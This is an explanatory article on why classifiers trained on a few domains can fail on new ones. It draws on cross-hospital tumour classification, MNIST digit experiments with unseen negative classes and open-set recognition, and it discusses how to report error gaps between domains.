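# Why classifiers trained on a few domains can fail sharply on new ones

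## Domains, error rates and the classifiers studied

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to an image of tissue, or "2" or "not 2" to a handwritten digit. A computer fits the rule to labelled examples, and researchers usually test it by measuring its error rate on further examples from the same source. Many classifiers pass that test and are then used elsewhere, such as at another hospital or on a kind of input missing from the training data. Domain generalization is the problem of learning, from several sources of data, a classifier that also works on a source absent from the training data. It is hardest when there are few training sources, and extra examples from those same sources may not help much.

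### One classifier, five hospitals

A standard example comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data. One dataset contains small square patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a neural network on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those three hospitals, 84.9% of patches from the fourth and 70.3% of patches from the fifth. Half the patches in each set showed tumour, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

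Each hospital here is a domain. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The distribution determines which inputs occur, how often, and which labels go with them. Two hospitals with different scanners are therefore different domains, as are two with identical scanners whose pathologists draw the edge of a tumour differently. A task can also be a domain, such as telling a 2 from a 4, with images of 2s and 4s as its inputs. Training domains are those that supplied labelled training data, and any other domain is new.

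For a classifier $h$ and a domain $D$, the error rate is the probability of a wrong label on a random example from $D$:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

In-domain error is the error rate on fresh examples from the training domains, and cross-domain error is the error rate on examples from a new domain. The gap is cross-domain error minus in-domain error, in percentage points. The tumour classifier had an in-domain error of 6.8%. Its cross-domain error was 15.1% at the fourth hospital and 29.7% at the fifth, so the gaps were 8.3 and 22.9 points.

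The gap between in-domain and new-domain accuracy can overstate the effect of changing domains, because the new domain may be harder even for a classifier trained on it. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the drop came from the change of hospital rather than from difficult tissue. The in-domain figure is also slightly inflated, because the in-domain test patches came from the same slides as the training patches. Accuracy on the fifth hospital varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

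The dataset still gives large gaps between in-domain and cross-domain error. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports results for a newly trained network of the same kind, using the same three hospitals, with an in-domain error of 3.4% and cross-domain errors of 21.3% and 32.7%. In-domain error was half what Koh's group found, and cross-domain error was higher. Little can be concluded from the rise, because error varies between seeds and Koh's group had used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training.

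Gaps are often smaller for classifiers built on pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to features from these models. Accuracy fell from 93.2% in-domain to 86.0% at other hospitals on a kidney-cancer task with one training hospital, and from 83.0% to 80.5% on a lung-cancer task with four. But the features can still identify the hospital of origin. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten foundation models by De Jong and colleagues, in which the features of all but one model predicted the hospital with 93–99% accuracy.

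### Drawing domains, then examples

Whether results on known domains should carry over to new ones depends on how the two are related. Much of the theory assumes two rounds of random sampling. The first round draws domains from a distribution over domains, and the second draws examples within each domain. The new domain is another draw from the same distribution. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) traces this model to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000.

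A training set has two sample sizes, the number of domains and the number of examples, and they can differ enormously. Three hospitals with 100,000 patches each provide 300,000 examples but only three domains. In *Domain Adaptation*, Foster, Kakade and Salakhutdinov (2011) treat the relevant averages within each training domain as known exactly, as if every domain had supplied unlimited data. All the remaining uncertainty then comes from the small number of domains.

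They aim for a low average error over new domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead fix a tolerable error rate and ask for a classifier that stays below it on nearly every domain. A classifier can meet the first aim but not the second. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a classifier with an average error of 25% could make no errors on three quarters of the domains and get every example wrong on the rest.

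Real benchmarks do not follow the idealized assumption that domains are drawn at random. Koh's group chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. The 22.9-point gap there is a real failure, but not an estimate of the gap at a typical hospital.

### What held-out data can guarantee

The ordinary safeguard in machine learning is to set some examples aside, train without them, and measure the error on them afterwards. The justification is a concentration bound. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives the principle: with high probability, the average over a sample lies close to the true mean, though the standard argument breaks down if the sample is the training data itself. For $m$ independent held-out examples, a true error rate $e$ and a measured one $\hat e$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

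$$\Pr(|\hat e - e| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than two points is below one in a thousand.

The error rate $e$ is defined under the distribution that produced the held-out examples. If those examples came from three hospitals, $e$ is the error rate at those three hospitals, and the bound holds however badly the classifier does at a fourth.

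One might hope to treat the three hospitals as a sample of hospitals. Suppose someone takes a finished classifier and tests it on $k$ randomly drawn domains with $m$ examples each. The variance of its average error is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{km},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the error rate from domain to domain and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ the spread from example to example inside a domain. More examples per domain shrink only the within-domain part. If error rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of ten points, three hospitals leave the average uncertain by nearly six points, no matter how many patches each one sends. Training domains are worse than this, since the training fitted the classifier to them and they no longer count as fresh draws. In their own experiments Foster and colleagues found much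 more variability between domains than within them, and concluded that further observations from domains already studied are uninformative about new ones.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how far off the usual estimate can be. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Unlike an error rate, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

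The researchers held back each of five sources in turn, trained on the other four, and compared two ways of predicting the AUROC on the held-back source. The first, shuffling the four sources together and testing on random portions, gave estimates that were too high by an average of 0.047 for logistic regression and 0.112 for a deep residual network. The second was a leave-one-domain-out test, which trains on three of the four sources, tests on the fourth, and repeats this for each source. Its average error over the five held-back sources was under 0.001 for logistic regression and about 0.006 for the network. The leave-one-domain-out test removes the optimistic bias, but with only four sources to work from, its individual estimates were still off by much more than these averages.

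### Generalization and adaptation

Domain adaptation is a related problem in which some data from the new domain is available. This data usually has no labels, according to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes the two problems by their training data. Domain generalization uses a labelled dataset from each training domain, and domain adaptation adds an unlabelled dataset from the test domain.

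Unlabelled data from the target domain can improve accuracy considerably. Vardi and colleagues adjusted a foundation model so that examples of the same class would have similar features whichever hospital they came from. When they had unlabelled images from the target hospital to align with, lung-cancer accuracy there rose from 76.2% to 84.3%. When they could only align four training hospitals with one another, accuracy at an unknown hospital rose from 80.5% to 82.5%. The gain was about four times as large with target images, though the starting points differ because the adaptation runs used a single training hospital.

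Papers use the terms "domain adaptation" and "domain generalization" inconsistently. The 2011 paper by Foster's group has "domain adaptation" in its title, but its classifiers get nothing from the new domain, a setting now called domain generalization. The method of Blanchard and colleagues is called "domain generalization", but its classifier takes an unlabelled sample from the new domain as an extra input when it makes predictions.

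### Changed inputs and changed labels

Two domains can differ in their inputs, in how labels relate to inputs, or in both. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while the labelling rule $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, one laboratory's stained tissue slides may be darker or pinker than another's, but both use the same criteria to identify a tumour. When the input-label relation $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the correct label for the same input depends on the domain. Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of tinted digits, is designed so that the relation between tint and label varies across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz single it out among their seven datasets for this reason; in the other six, the domain mostly changes how the images look.

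Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested the two kinds of change separately for pathology classifiers. One set of tests moved logistic regression between the five Dutch hospitals, where scanners, staining and patients vary but the definition of a tumour patch is fixed. Another moved it between datasets whose "positive" class means different things, such as lymph-node tumour in one and a type of bowel polyp in the other. More labelled training data improved the match between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies in the new domain when only the hospital changed, but tended to worsen it when the definition changed. The worsening was strong in only one of the four dataset pairs, and tissue and site changed along with the definition.

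Under covariate shift, a single correct rule exists for all domains, but the training data may not determine it. Suppose a classifier must recognize 2s, and its negative examples are 9s in one domain and 7s in another. The rule for what counts as a 2 is the same in both. But checking for a closed loop at the top of the figure separates 2s from 9s very well and is nearly useless for separating 2s from 7s. A single feature's relation to the label can therefore shift between domains even when the rule for whole images does not, so a classifier built from such features can fail under covariate shift alone.

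### The classifiers and the digits

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}.$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the training labels most probable, often with a penalty on large weights. The classifier is linear, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a plane in the space of features. The method is old, but researchers still routinely apply it to features from large modern networks, as Koyun did.

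A basic support vector machine (SVM) also has a flat boundary. Training picks the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, while penalizing examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side.

Kernels let the boundary bend. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a measure of similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the width $\sigma$. A kernel method scores a new input by its weighted similarity to the training examples $x_i$:

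$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + b.$$

For $k$ to be a kernel, the matrix of similarities among any set of inputs must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. This condition makes $k$ an inner product in some feature space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. An SVM that uses $k$ is a linear classifier in that space, though its boundary in the original input space can be curved.

All of these classifiers need a way to handle data from several domains. The simplest is pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which merges all the examples and minimizes the average error or a smooth stand-in for it. Pooled training ignores which domain each example came from, but it has been hard to beat. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare it with eight methods that do use the domains, and found that careful pooled training matched or outdid the best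 results then known. On the Dutch hospitals, three methods that use the domains scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the fifth hospital, against 70.3% for pooling. More recently, Vardi's group did get a modest gain from using the domains, improving by two points when they aligned four hospitals.

Many of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as essentially solved. Yet Foster and colleagues reported a logistic regression that had about 0.5% error when telling 2s from other even digits and 35% error when telling them from odd ones. Because MNIST is so easy, hard images are a poor explanation for this failure.

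## The digit experiments: training on some digits, testing on others

The logistic regression that failed on odd digits comes from experiments in *Domain Adaptation: A Small Sample Statistical Approach*, which Foster and colleagues published at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics in 2012.

### Even digits, then odd digits

The researchers trained logistic regression to distinguish 2s from other even digits, using four training domains: 2 versus 0, 2 versus 4, 2 versus 6 and 2 versus 8. A deep belief network, an early kind of deep neural network that learns from unlabelled data, first converted each image's raw pixels into features for the classifier. The classifier's error rate was about 0.5% on new images of even digits, but 35% when it had to distinguish 2s from odd digits.

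The 0.5% figure comes from images outside the training set, so the classifier had learned to tell 2s from 0s, 4s, 6s and 8s in general rather than simply memorizing its examples. This skill did not carry over to odd digits.

Foster and colleagues also report the same failure with SVMs using various kernels, and with linear and logistic regression on other features. Error rates rose by "hundreds to thousands of percent", depending on the details. That range is very wide. Starting from 0.5%, a rise of 300% gives an error rate of only 2%, while the rise to 35% is about 7,000%. Their report is decent evidence that the failure is not peculiar to one method, but they print no table of these results, so readers can't tell which methods failed badly and which only slightly.

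### Odd digits mistaken for 2s

The classifier can make two kinds of error. It can miss a 2, or it can raise a false alarm by calling another digit a 2. If a fraction $\pi$ of the test images are 2s, the miss rate is $m$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, then

$$\mathrm{err} = \pi m + (1-\pi)a.$$

The 2s are the same kind of image in both tests, so the classifier should miss the same fraction of them. If the five even digits were equally frequent in the even-digit test, 2s made up a fifth of the images, and an overall error of 0.5% means that the classifier missed at most 2.5% of them. Missed 2s therefore explain very little of the 35%, and nearly all the new errors must be odd digits that the classifier called "2".

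The number of odd digits this represents depends on the share of 2s in the second test, which the paper does not give. Two plausible mixes are equal numbers of all six digits and the half-and-half mix that the researchers used in their later experiments. The figures below ignore the few misses.

| Mix of test images | Odd digits called "2" | Odd digits among all images called "2" | Error from always answering "not 2" |
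|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits, equally frequent | about 42% | about 68% | 17% |
| Half 2s, half odd digits | about 70% | about 41% | 50% |

On even digits, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.6% with equal frequencies and 1% with the half-and-half mix. With equal frequencies, the trained classifier did worse on the odd-digit test than a rule that never answers "2".

These numbers don't show why the classifier failed. It might have scored odd digits below 2s, as it should, but used a cut-off that was too low for them. A higher cut-off would then fix most of the errors. Or its scores for odd digits and 2s might have overlapped so much that no cut-off would work. The even-odd test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a miss rate of 2.5% with a false-alarm rate of 42% is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.57 to 0.99.

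### Eight pairs for training, a ninth for testing

The second experiment measured AUROC directly. It used nine domains, each pairing 2 with one of the other digits. Foster and colleagues trained on eight domains and tested on the ninth, which was 2 versus 9 in the first run, and then held out other digits in turn. Each domain had 2,000 examples, half of them 2s. The training set held only 1,000 images of each digit, so the same thousand 2s must have appeared in all eight training domains, and only the negatives (the examples that are not 2s) differed between them.

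The deep belief network supplied 2,000 features. A greedy procedure added them to a linear model one at a time, each time picking the feature that most reduced the squared error on the training data. As the model grew, the researchers tracked its AUROC on new images from the eight training pairs and on images from the ninth pair.

As the model gained features, AUROC kept rising on the training pairs but fell rapidly after the first few features on the held-out pair, 2 versus 9. Averaged over the choice of held-out digit, a gap between training and held-out AUROC appeared almost immediately. Results varied a lot by digit, with performance peaking after a handful of features on some held-out pairs and continuing to improve on others.

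As the model grew, it became worse at ranking 2s above the new digit. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain this result, because AUROC does not depend on one. Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem, because the score on fresh images from the eight known pairs was still rising. Someone who used that score to choose the number of features would have kept adding them.

Training covered eight of the nine possible pairs, leaving out only one digit, yet the in-domain score was still a poor guide to performance on the new pair. The even-odd classifier's failure may be less surprising, since it had seen fewer than half of the possible negatives. The greedy procedure was part of the cause here. An alternative from the same paper, which prefers features with a consistent effect across the training pairs, had a smaller drop in score on the new pair. The ordinary procedure also did badly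 on new classes when the task was to judge whether two images show the same kind of thing.

### What a flat boundary does with unseen digits

A linear classifier labels an input "2" when the score $w\cdot x + b$ is positive. These inputs fill a half-space, which contains every point on one side of the boundary, however far from it.

Suppose a classifier for the digit 2 uses two features, with the 2s clustered around $(2, 0)$ and all the known negatives around $(-2, 0)$. The rule "predict 2 if $x_1 > 0$" separates them perfectly. But it also classifies a new digit around $(1, 10)$ as a 2, even though that digit is about ten units from the 2s, in a direction where there was no training data. Tilting the boundary slightly gives the rule "predict 2 if $x_1 - 0.15x_2 > 0$". Both old clusters keep their labels because $x_2$ is close to zero there, but the new digit now scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and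 is classified as "not 2".

Both rules classify the training data perfectly, so we can't tell from it which is better for the new digit. An SVM would learn the first because it has the wider margin between the known clusters, but the width of that margin is unrelated to where the new digit lies.

A single real feature can help to tell 2s from several other digits, so the split into even and odd digits may be an unusually hard case. Closed loops help to tell 2s from 0s, 6s, 8s, 9s and some handwritten 4s, but not from 1s, 3s, 5s or 7s. A classifier that relied on them would do well on even digits but tend to mistake those four odd digits for 2s. Foster's group did not report which features the even-odd classifier relied on, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, four training digits chosen at random would often work better than the four even ones, because they would usually include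 some negatives without loops.

### Why reweighting the old examples fails

A common remedy for a change in the inputs is to give more weight to the training examples that look most like the test data. It rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an input and $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the densities of inputs in the two settings. The identity holds only if every input that can occur in the test can also occur in training.

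The even-odd test violates this condition. The digits 0, 4, 6 and 8 do not occur in the second test, so their correct weight is zero. The odd digits do occur there, but the training data has no examples of them to weight. That leaves only the 2s, which a classifier can fit perfectly by answering "2" to everything. Applying the remedy exactly would therefore make the false-alarm rate 100%.

Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018) argue in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* that if some negatives had no chance of entering the labelled set, reweighting that set is not enough, and the learner needs unlabelled examples that include them. In one of their examples, a medical check-up, patients with a disease may represent the positive class well, but the healthy people who ask for an examination are not typical of healthy people in general.

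### Recognition with unknown classes

Computer-vision researchers study this situation as open-set recognition, where the test includes classes absent from training. The usual formulation, which *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) sets out, has $K$ known classes and one extra label, $K+1$, for everything unknown. The classifier must sort the known classes correctly and reject the unknown ones. The digit test is simpler in one respect, because an unseen digit needs no extra label and belongs with the other digits under "not 2".

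Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized this one-class version in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They identified a half-space problem in linear SVMs. An SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels everything on one side of its boundary "dog", however far it is from the training data, so a raccoon may well be labeled "dog" too. They also pointed out that one additional training example can move the boundary a long way in regions far from the data.

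To measure the danger they define open space $O$ as the region far from any training example. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both the positive training examples and the part of open space with a positive label. The open space risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx},$$

the share of the positive region that lies in open space. Training then minimizes $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

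For a half-space, the risk is close to its maximum. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius $r$, open space is the shell between that ball and a larger ball of radius $R$ with the same centre, and the boundary passes through that centre. In $d$ dimensions, the risk is then $1 - (r/R)^d$. With 2,000 features and an outer ball only 1% wider than the inner one, all but about two billionths of the positive region is open space. This shows how little of the region labelled "2" the training data cover, but it doesn't predict how often the classifier will misread an actual digit, because real images are not spread evenly through that volume.

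Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a second plane parallel to the first and accepting only inputs between the two. In the two-feature example, this would reject a new digit at $(50, 0)$, far beyond the 2s, but would still accept the one at $(1, 10)$, because the region between the planes has no limit in the directions parallel to them.

They tested the method on photographs of 88 kinds of object and varied the number of negative classes in training from 30 down to 3. They scored classifiers by the F-measure, which combines the share of positives found with the share of "yes" answers that are right:

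$$F = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The F-measure fell as the number of training classes shrank, for a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and the slab method alike. With three negative classes the slab method made 8,129 fewer false alarms than the linear SVM. This is the same kind of failure as with the digits, in a much harder task, though some of the difficulty may come from the test negatives, which were from a different photo collection.

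Another of their experiments kept the training data fixed and changed the test. The classifiers learned to verify the identities of 12 people from photographs of their faces. The linear SVM and the slab method both scored highly when only those 12 people appeared in the test. When the test also included strangers, up to 82 of them, the slab method scored much higher than the SVM.

Text classifiers have the same weakness. Li, Liu and Ng (2010), in *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification*, trained classifiers to recognize one topic, using one or two other topics as negatives. A linear or kernel SVM is hard to beat when the test contains no new topics, and theirs had F-measures between 0.964 and 0.990 on news stories and newsgroup posts. They then added documents on unseen topics to the test negatives, without changing the positives. The scores of the SVM and of naive Bayes,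 a simple classifier based on word frequencies, dropped steadily as they added more documents.

Some of that drop occurs because adding negatives to a test produces more false alarms, and so a lower F-measure, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. But Li and colleagues also varied the kind of topic they added, and scores fell faster when the new topics came from a different broad category, such as politics instead of science, than when they were closely related to the training negatives. We would expect this pattern geometrically, since unseen negatives that resemble the known ones will mostly fall on the same side of the boundary.

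The fall on the newsgroup posts was even steeper after training on two negative topics than after training on one. However, the researchers added new documents in proportion to the number of ordinary test negatives, so each step added roughly twice as many as with one topic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a second training domain helps.

A classifier could instead ignore the negatives and learn what a 2 looks like. Foster's group think that a good model of how 2s are written should work in many settings, but that such models are hard to specify. The difficulty showed in the text experiments, where a one-class SVM, which learns from positive examples alone, did poorly. The most robust methods discarded the labelled negatives but used the unlabelled test documents to find new negatives, which makes them a form of domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.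 On the newsgroup posts, several of these methods kept roughly constant scores however many unseen topics Li's group added.

### Whether the test is fair

One can reasonably object that the even-odd test requires something the classifier was never taught. It was trained to distinguish 2s from other even digits, and it did that almost perfectly. Foster's group themselves say that the failure is to be expected, because the experiment violates the conditions under which learning theory guarantees success.

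The objection is mathematically correct, but the test is still relevant. People who build a detector usually want it to recognize its target whatever the other inputs are. Li's group give the example of a spam filter trained on a university's email and then used at a company, where the spam may look much the same but the legitimate mail is quite different. Nobody can list every kind of legitimate email in advance, and the filter's builders could not detect the problem from its error rate at the university. The eight-pair experiment is also harder to dismiss as unfair, since its training data included every negative digit but one.

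The objection does limit how far the 35% figure applies. In these experiments, a new domain means a new kind of negative, with the positives unchanged. When a tumour classifier moves to another hospital, the slides look different, but both tumour and healthy tissue were present in training. The new inputs may therefore lie much closer to the old ones, and reweighting or similar corrections are more likely to help. The 34.5-point gap between even and odd digits therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of the gap between two hospitals.

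The evidence has other limits. All the results on recognizing a 2 come from one dataset and one target digit, with four or eight training domains. The domains are not random draws from a larger population, as the theory assumes. The first experiment split them by parity, and the second used all nine possible pairs. Holding out each digit in turn gives nine tests, but any two of them share seven of their eight training domains, so the tests are far from independent.

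### Tests with newer networks

No one seems to have published a repeat of the even-odd test with a current network. The closest experiment on MNIST is by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell even digits from odd ones. The labelled negatives were only 1s, 3s and 5s, so 7s and 9s appeared in training only among the unlabelled images. The network's error rate was about 4.1%, compared with 4.6% for a version of the method that had no labelled negatives. Both versions had unlabelled images of every digit. The experiment shows that a network can cope when some kinds of negative are missing from the labelled data but present in the unlabelled data. It didn't test how badly the network would do without those unlabelled images.

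Researchers have continued to study open-set recognition in deep networks. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes methods that reduce open space risk by changing a network's final layer or using statistics of its internal activity. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) identifies the size of the space of unknown inputs as a central difficulty.

Pretraining appears to help. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compared several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with some classes treated as unknown. CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge number of captioned images, separated known from unknown classes best. But cats and trucks are common in captioned images, so CLIP's pretraining very probably included the "unknown" classes, with captions naming them. The logistic regression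 in the digit test had no labelled examples of odd digits, so a fair repeat with a pretrained network would need a class that was also missing from the pretraining.

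## What a small error rate shows and what it hides

The digit classifier got 0.5% of new images wrong when the other digits were even, and 35% when they were odd. Its error rate rose by 34.5 percentage points, or 70-fold, and its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 65%. All three descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions of the failure, and for some pairs of classifiers, which one failed worse depends on the description used.

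### Points, ratios and log-odds

The difference in percentage points amounts to 345 extra mistakes in every thousand images. Anyone deciding whether to use a classifier needs this number, because the harm usually grows with the number of mistakes.

The ratio compares how often mistakes happen. Correcting them by hand would take 70 times as many people for the same number of images. In one version of their paper, Foster and colleagues call the change a "7000% increase". Strictly, it is 6,900%, since a doubling is an increase of 100%. Dividing accuracies instead of error rates makes the same failure look mild, because accuracy fell by only 35% of its starting value.

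Ratios look extreme when the starting error is tiny. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 0.5% can grow up to 200-fold, while one that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold. A tiny starting rate also makes the ratio unstable. On 5,000 test images, roughly the number of even digits in the MNIST test set, 0.5% means 25 mistakes. If the error rate on the new domain is 35%, ten fewer mistakes by chance on the original test would make the ratio 117, and ten more would make it 50. The difference between the two error rates would only change from 34.7 to 34.3 percentage points.

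Two other scales stretch out the region near 100%, where accuracy has little room to move. For an accuracy $a$, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The log-odds of a correct classification fell from 5.3 to 0.6 in the digit test. On this scale, an improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is as large as one from 50% to 91%.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit fell from 2.58 to 0.39. If the distances of the examples' scores from the cut-off followed a bell curve, counting distances on the correct side as positive and on the wrong side as negative, the probit would be their average in standard deviations. This is only approximate for the digits, because the test mixes odd digits with 2s, whose scores did not change.

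Both scales help compare classifiers that start from different accuracies. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) used log-odds in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* because accuracies on old and new test sets fell closest to a straight line on that scale.

The measures can give very different results. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram* lists classifiers whose accuracy fell under stricter tests, such as those on new patients. One fell from 99.92% to 95.49%. Others fell much further, from about 99% to about 55%, when the domain changed or the task was to locate the damage to the heart. The table compares these results with those for the digits and for the tumour classifier at the fifth Dutch hospital.

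| Test | Error before and after | Difference | Ratio | Fall in log-odds | Fall in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even then odd | 0.5%, 35% | 34.5 points | 70 | 4.7 | 2.19 |
| Heart attacks, stricter test | 0.08%, 4.51% | 4.4 points | 56 | 4.1 | 1.46 |
| Heart attacks, largest falls | about 1%, about 45% | 44 points | 45 | 4.4 | 2.20 |
| Tumours, fifth hospital | 6.8%, 29.7% | 22.9 points | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.96 |

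The tumour classifier lost five times as many points as the heart-attack classifier in the second row, but it changed by far the least on the other three measures. Most users would still worry more about the tumour classifier, which was wrong on nearly a third of the new patches.

### The trouble with percent drop

Computer-vision researchers have often summarized the gap between a classifier's score on its own dataset and its score on another as a "percent drop", the fall in score divided by the starting score. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, object that this leaves out the starting score. A classifier that falls from 100% to 25% has the same 75% drop as one that falls from 25% to about 6%, even though the second never learned its own dataset properly.

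They propose a cross-dataset measure instead, which uses the difference between the score on the classifier's own dataset and its mean score on others:

$$CD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{Self}-\text{Mean Others})/100}}.$$

A value above 0.5 indicates a loss on other datasets.

In one test, the researchers trained SVMs to recognize 40 kinds of object from one photo collection, then tested them on that collection and two others. With older, hand-designed image features, accuracy was 25% on the training collection and averaged 12% on the other two. With features from a neural network, it was 73% and about 38%. Percent drop improved slightly, from 51.5% to 47.9%, but CD worsened from 0.53 to 0.58.

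The criticism of percent drop is right, but CD does little to fix the problem. It depends only on the difference in points, so falls from 100% to 65% and from 40% to 5% both give 0.59. It also can't rise above 0.73, because the difference can't exceed 100 points. Meanwhile, accuracy on the other collections had tripled, which is hard to guess from either measure. Reporting both scores is simpler and loses no information.

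Error rates on the original and new domains can't show whether a classifier transfers badly or the new domain is hard for any classifier. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines two ratios that help distinguish these cases. Normalized transfer error divides the method's error on the new domain by the lowest error that any of a set of methods achieves there. Transfer deterioration divides that same error by the method's error after retraining on the new domain, so it indicates how much the method would gain from data in that domain. A method that is equally bad everywhere has low transfer deterioration, so that ratio is not useful by itself.

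The digit failure is large on the normalized measure. Good algorithms tell one digit from all the others with less than 1% error, so the best error on 2s and odd digits is probably below 1% too, which would put the ratio above 35. The tumour failure is milder. Adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training set cut the error there from 29.0% to 17.1%, a ratio of 1.7.

### How averaging hides a failing domain

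Suppose 99% of the cases in a test come from the training domains and 1% from a new one, with the error rates from the digits. The overall error is

$$0.99 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 35\% = 0.845\%.$$

The overall error rate is still under 1%, and a developer might well be pleased with it. Yet the new domain produces 41% of the mistakes, though it supplies only one case in a hundred. The overall error rate reaches 1% only when the new domain makes up about 1.4% of cases. If the classifier is used where every case comes from the new domain, its error rate is 35%.

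In real test sets, average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy in one group. Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network trained on it by ordinary pooling had an average accuracy of 81%, but an accuracy of 34% in one of the groups that broke this pattern.

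Testing on a new domain separately doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the average over that domain can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 944 models on the Dutch tumour slides. Over the whole fifth hospital, models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do better. But on 60,000 patches, about 40% of the hospital's total, those models tended to do worse. The researchers had searched for patches with this pattern, which makes the result less surprising. Still, random subsets did not show the reversal, and the researchers used different models for the search and the final test.

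### Error bars for images and for domains

For an error rate $e$ measured on $m$ independent images, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{e(1-e)/m}$. With 5,000 images and an error of 0.5%, that is about 0.2 percentage points. Andreassen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more exact for small counts. For the same numbers, it runs from 0.32% to 0.74%. By either method, the even-digit error is very probably below 1%. Both account only for chance in which even digits were in the test, not for variation between domains.

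Evaluators of language models face a similar choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the paper, intervals for the wider population are larger because they account for the selection of the questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. When a classifier is tested across domains, the domains themselves are the selected sample, and there are usually far fewer domains than questions.

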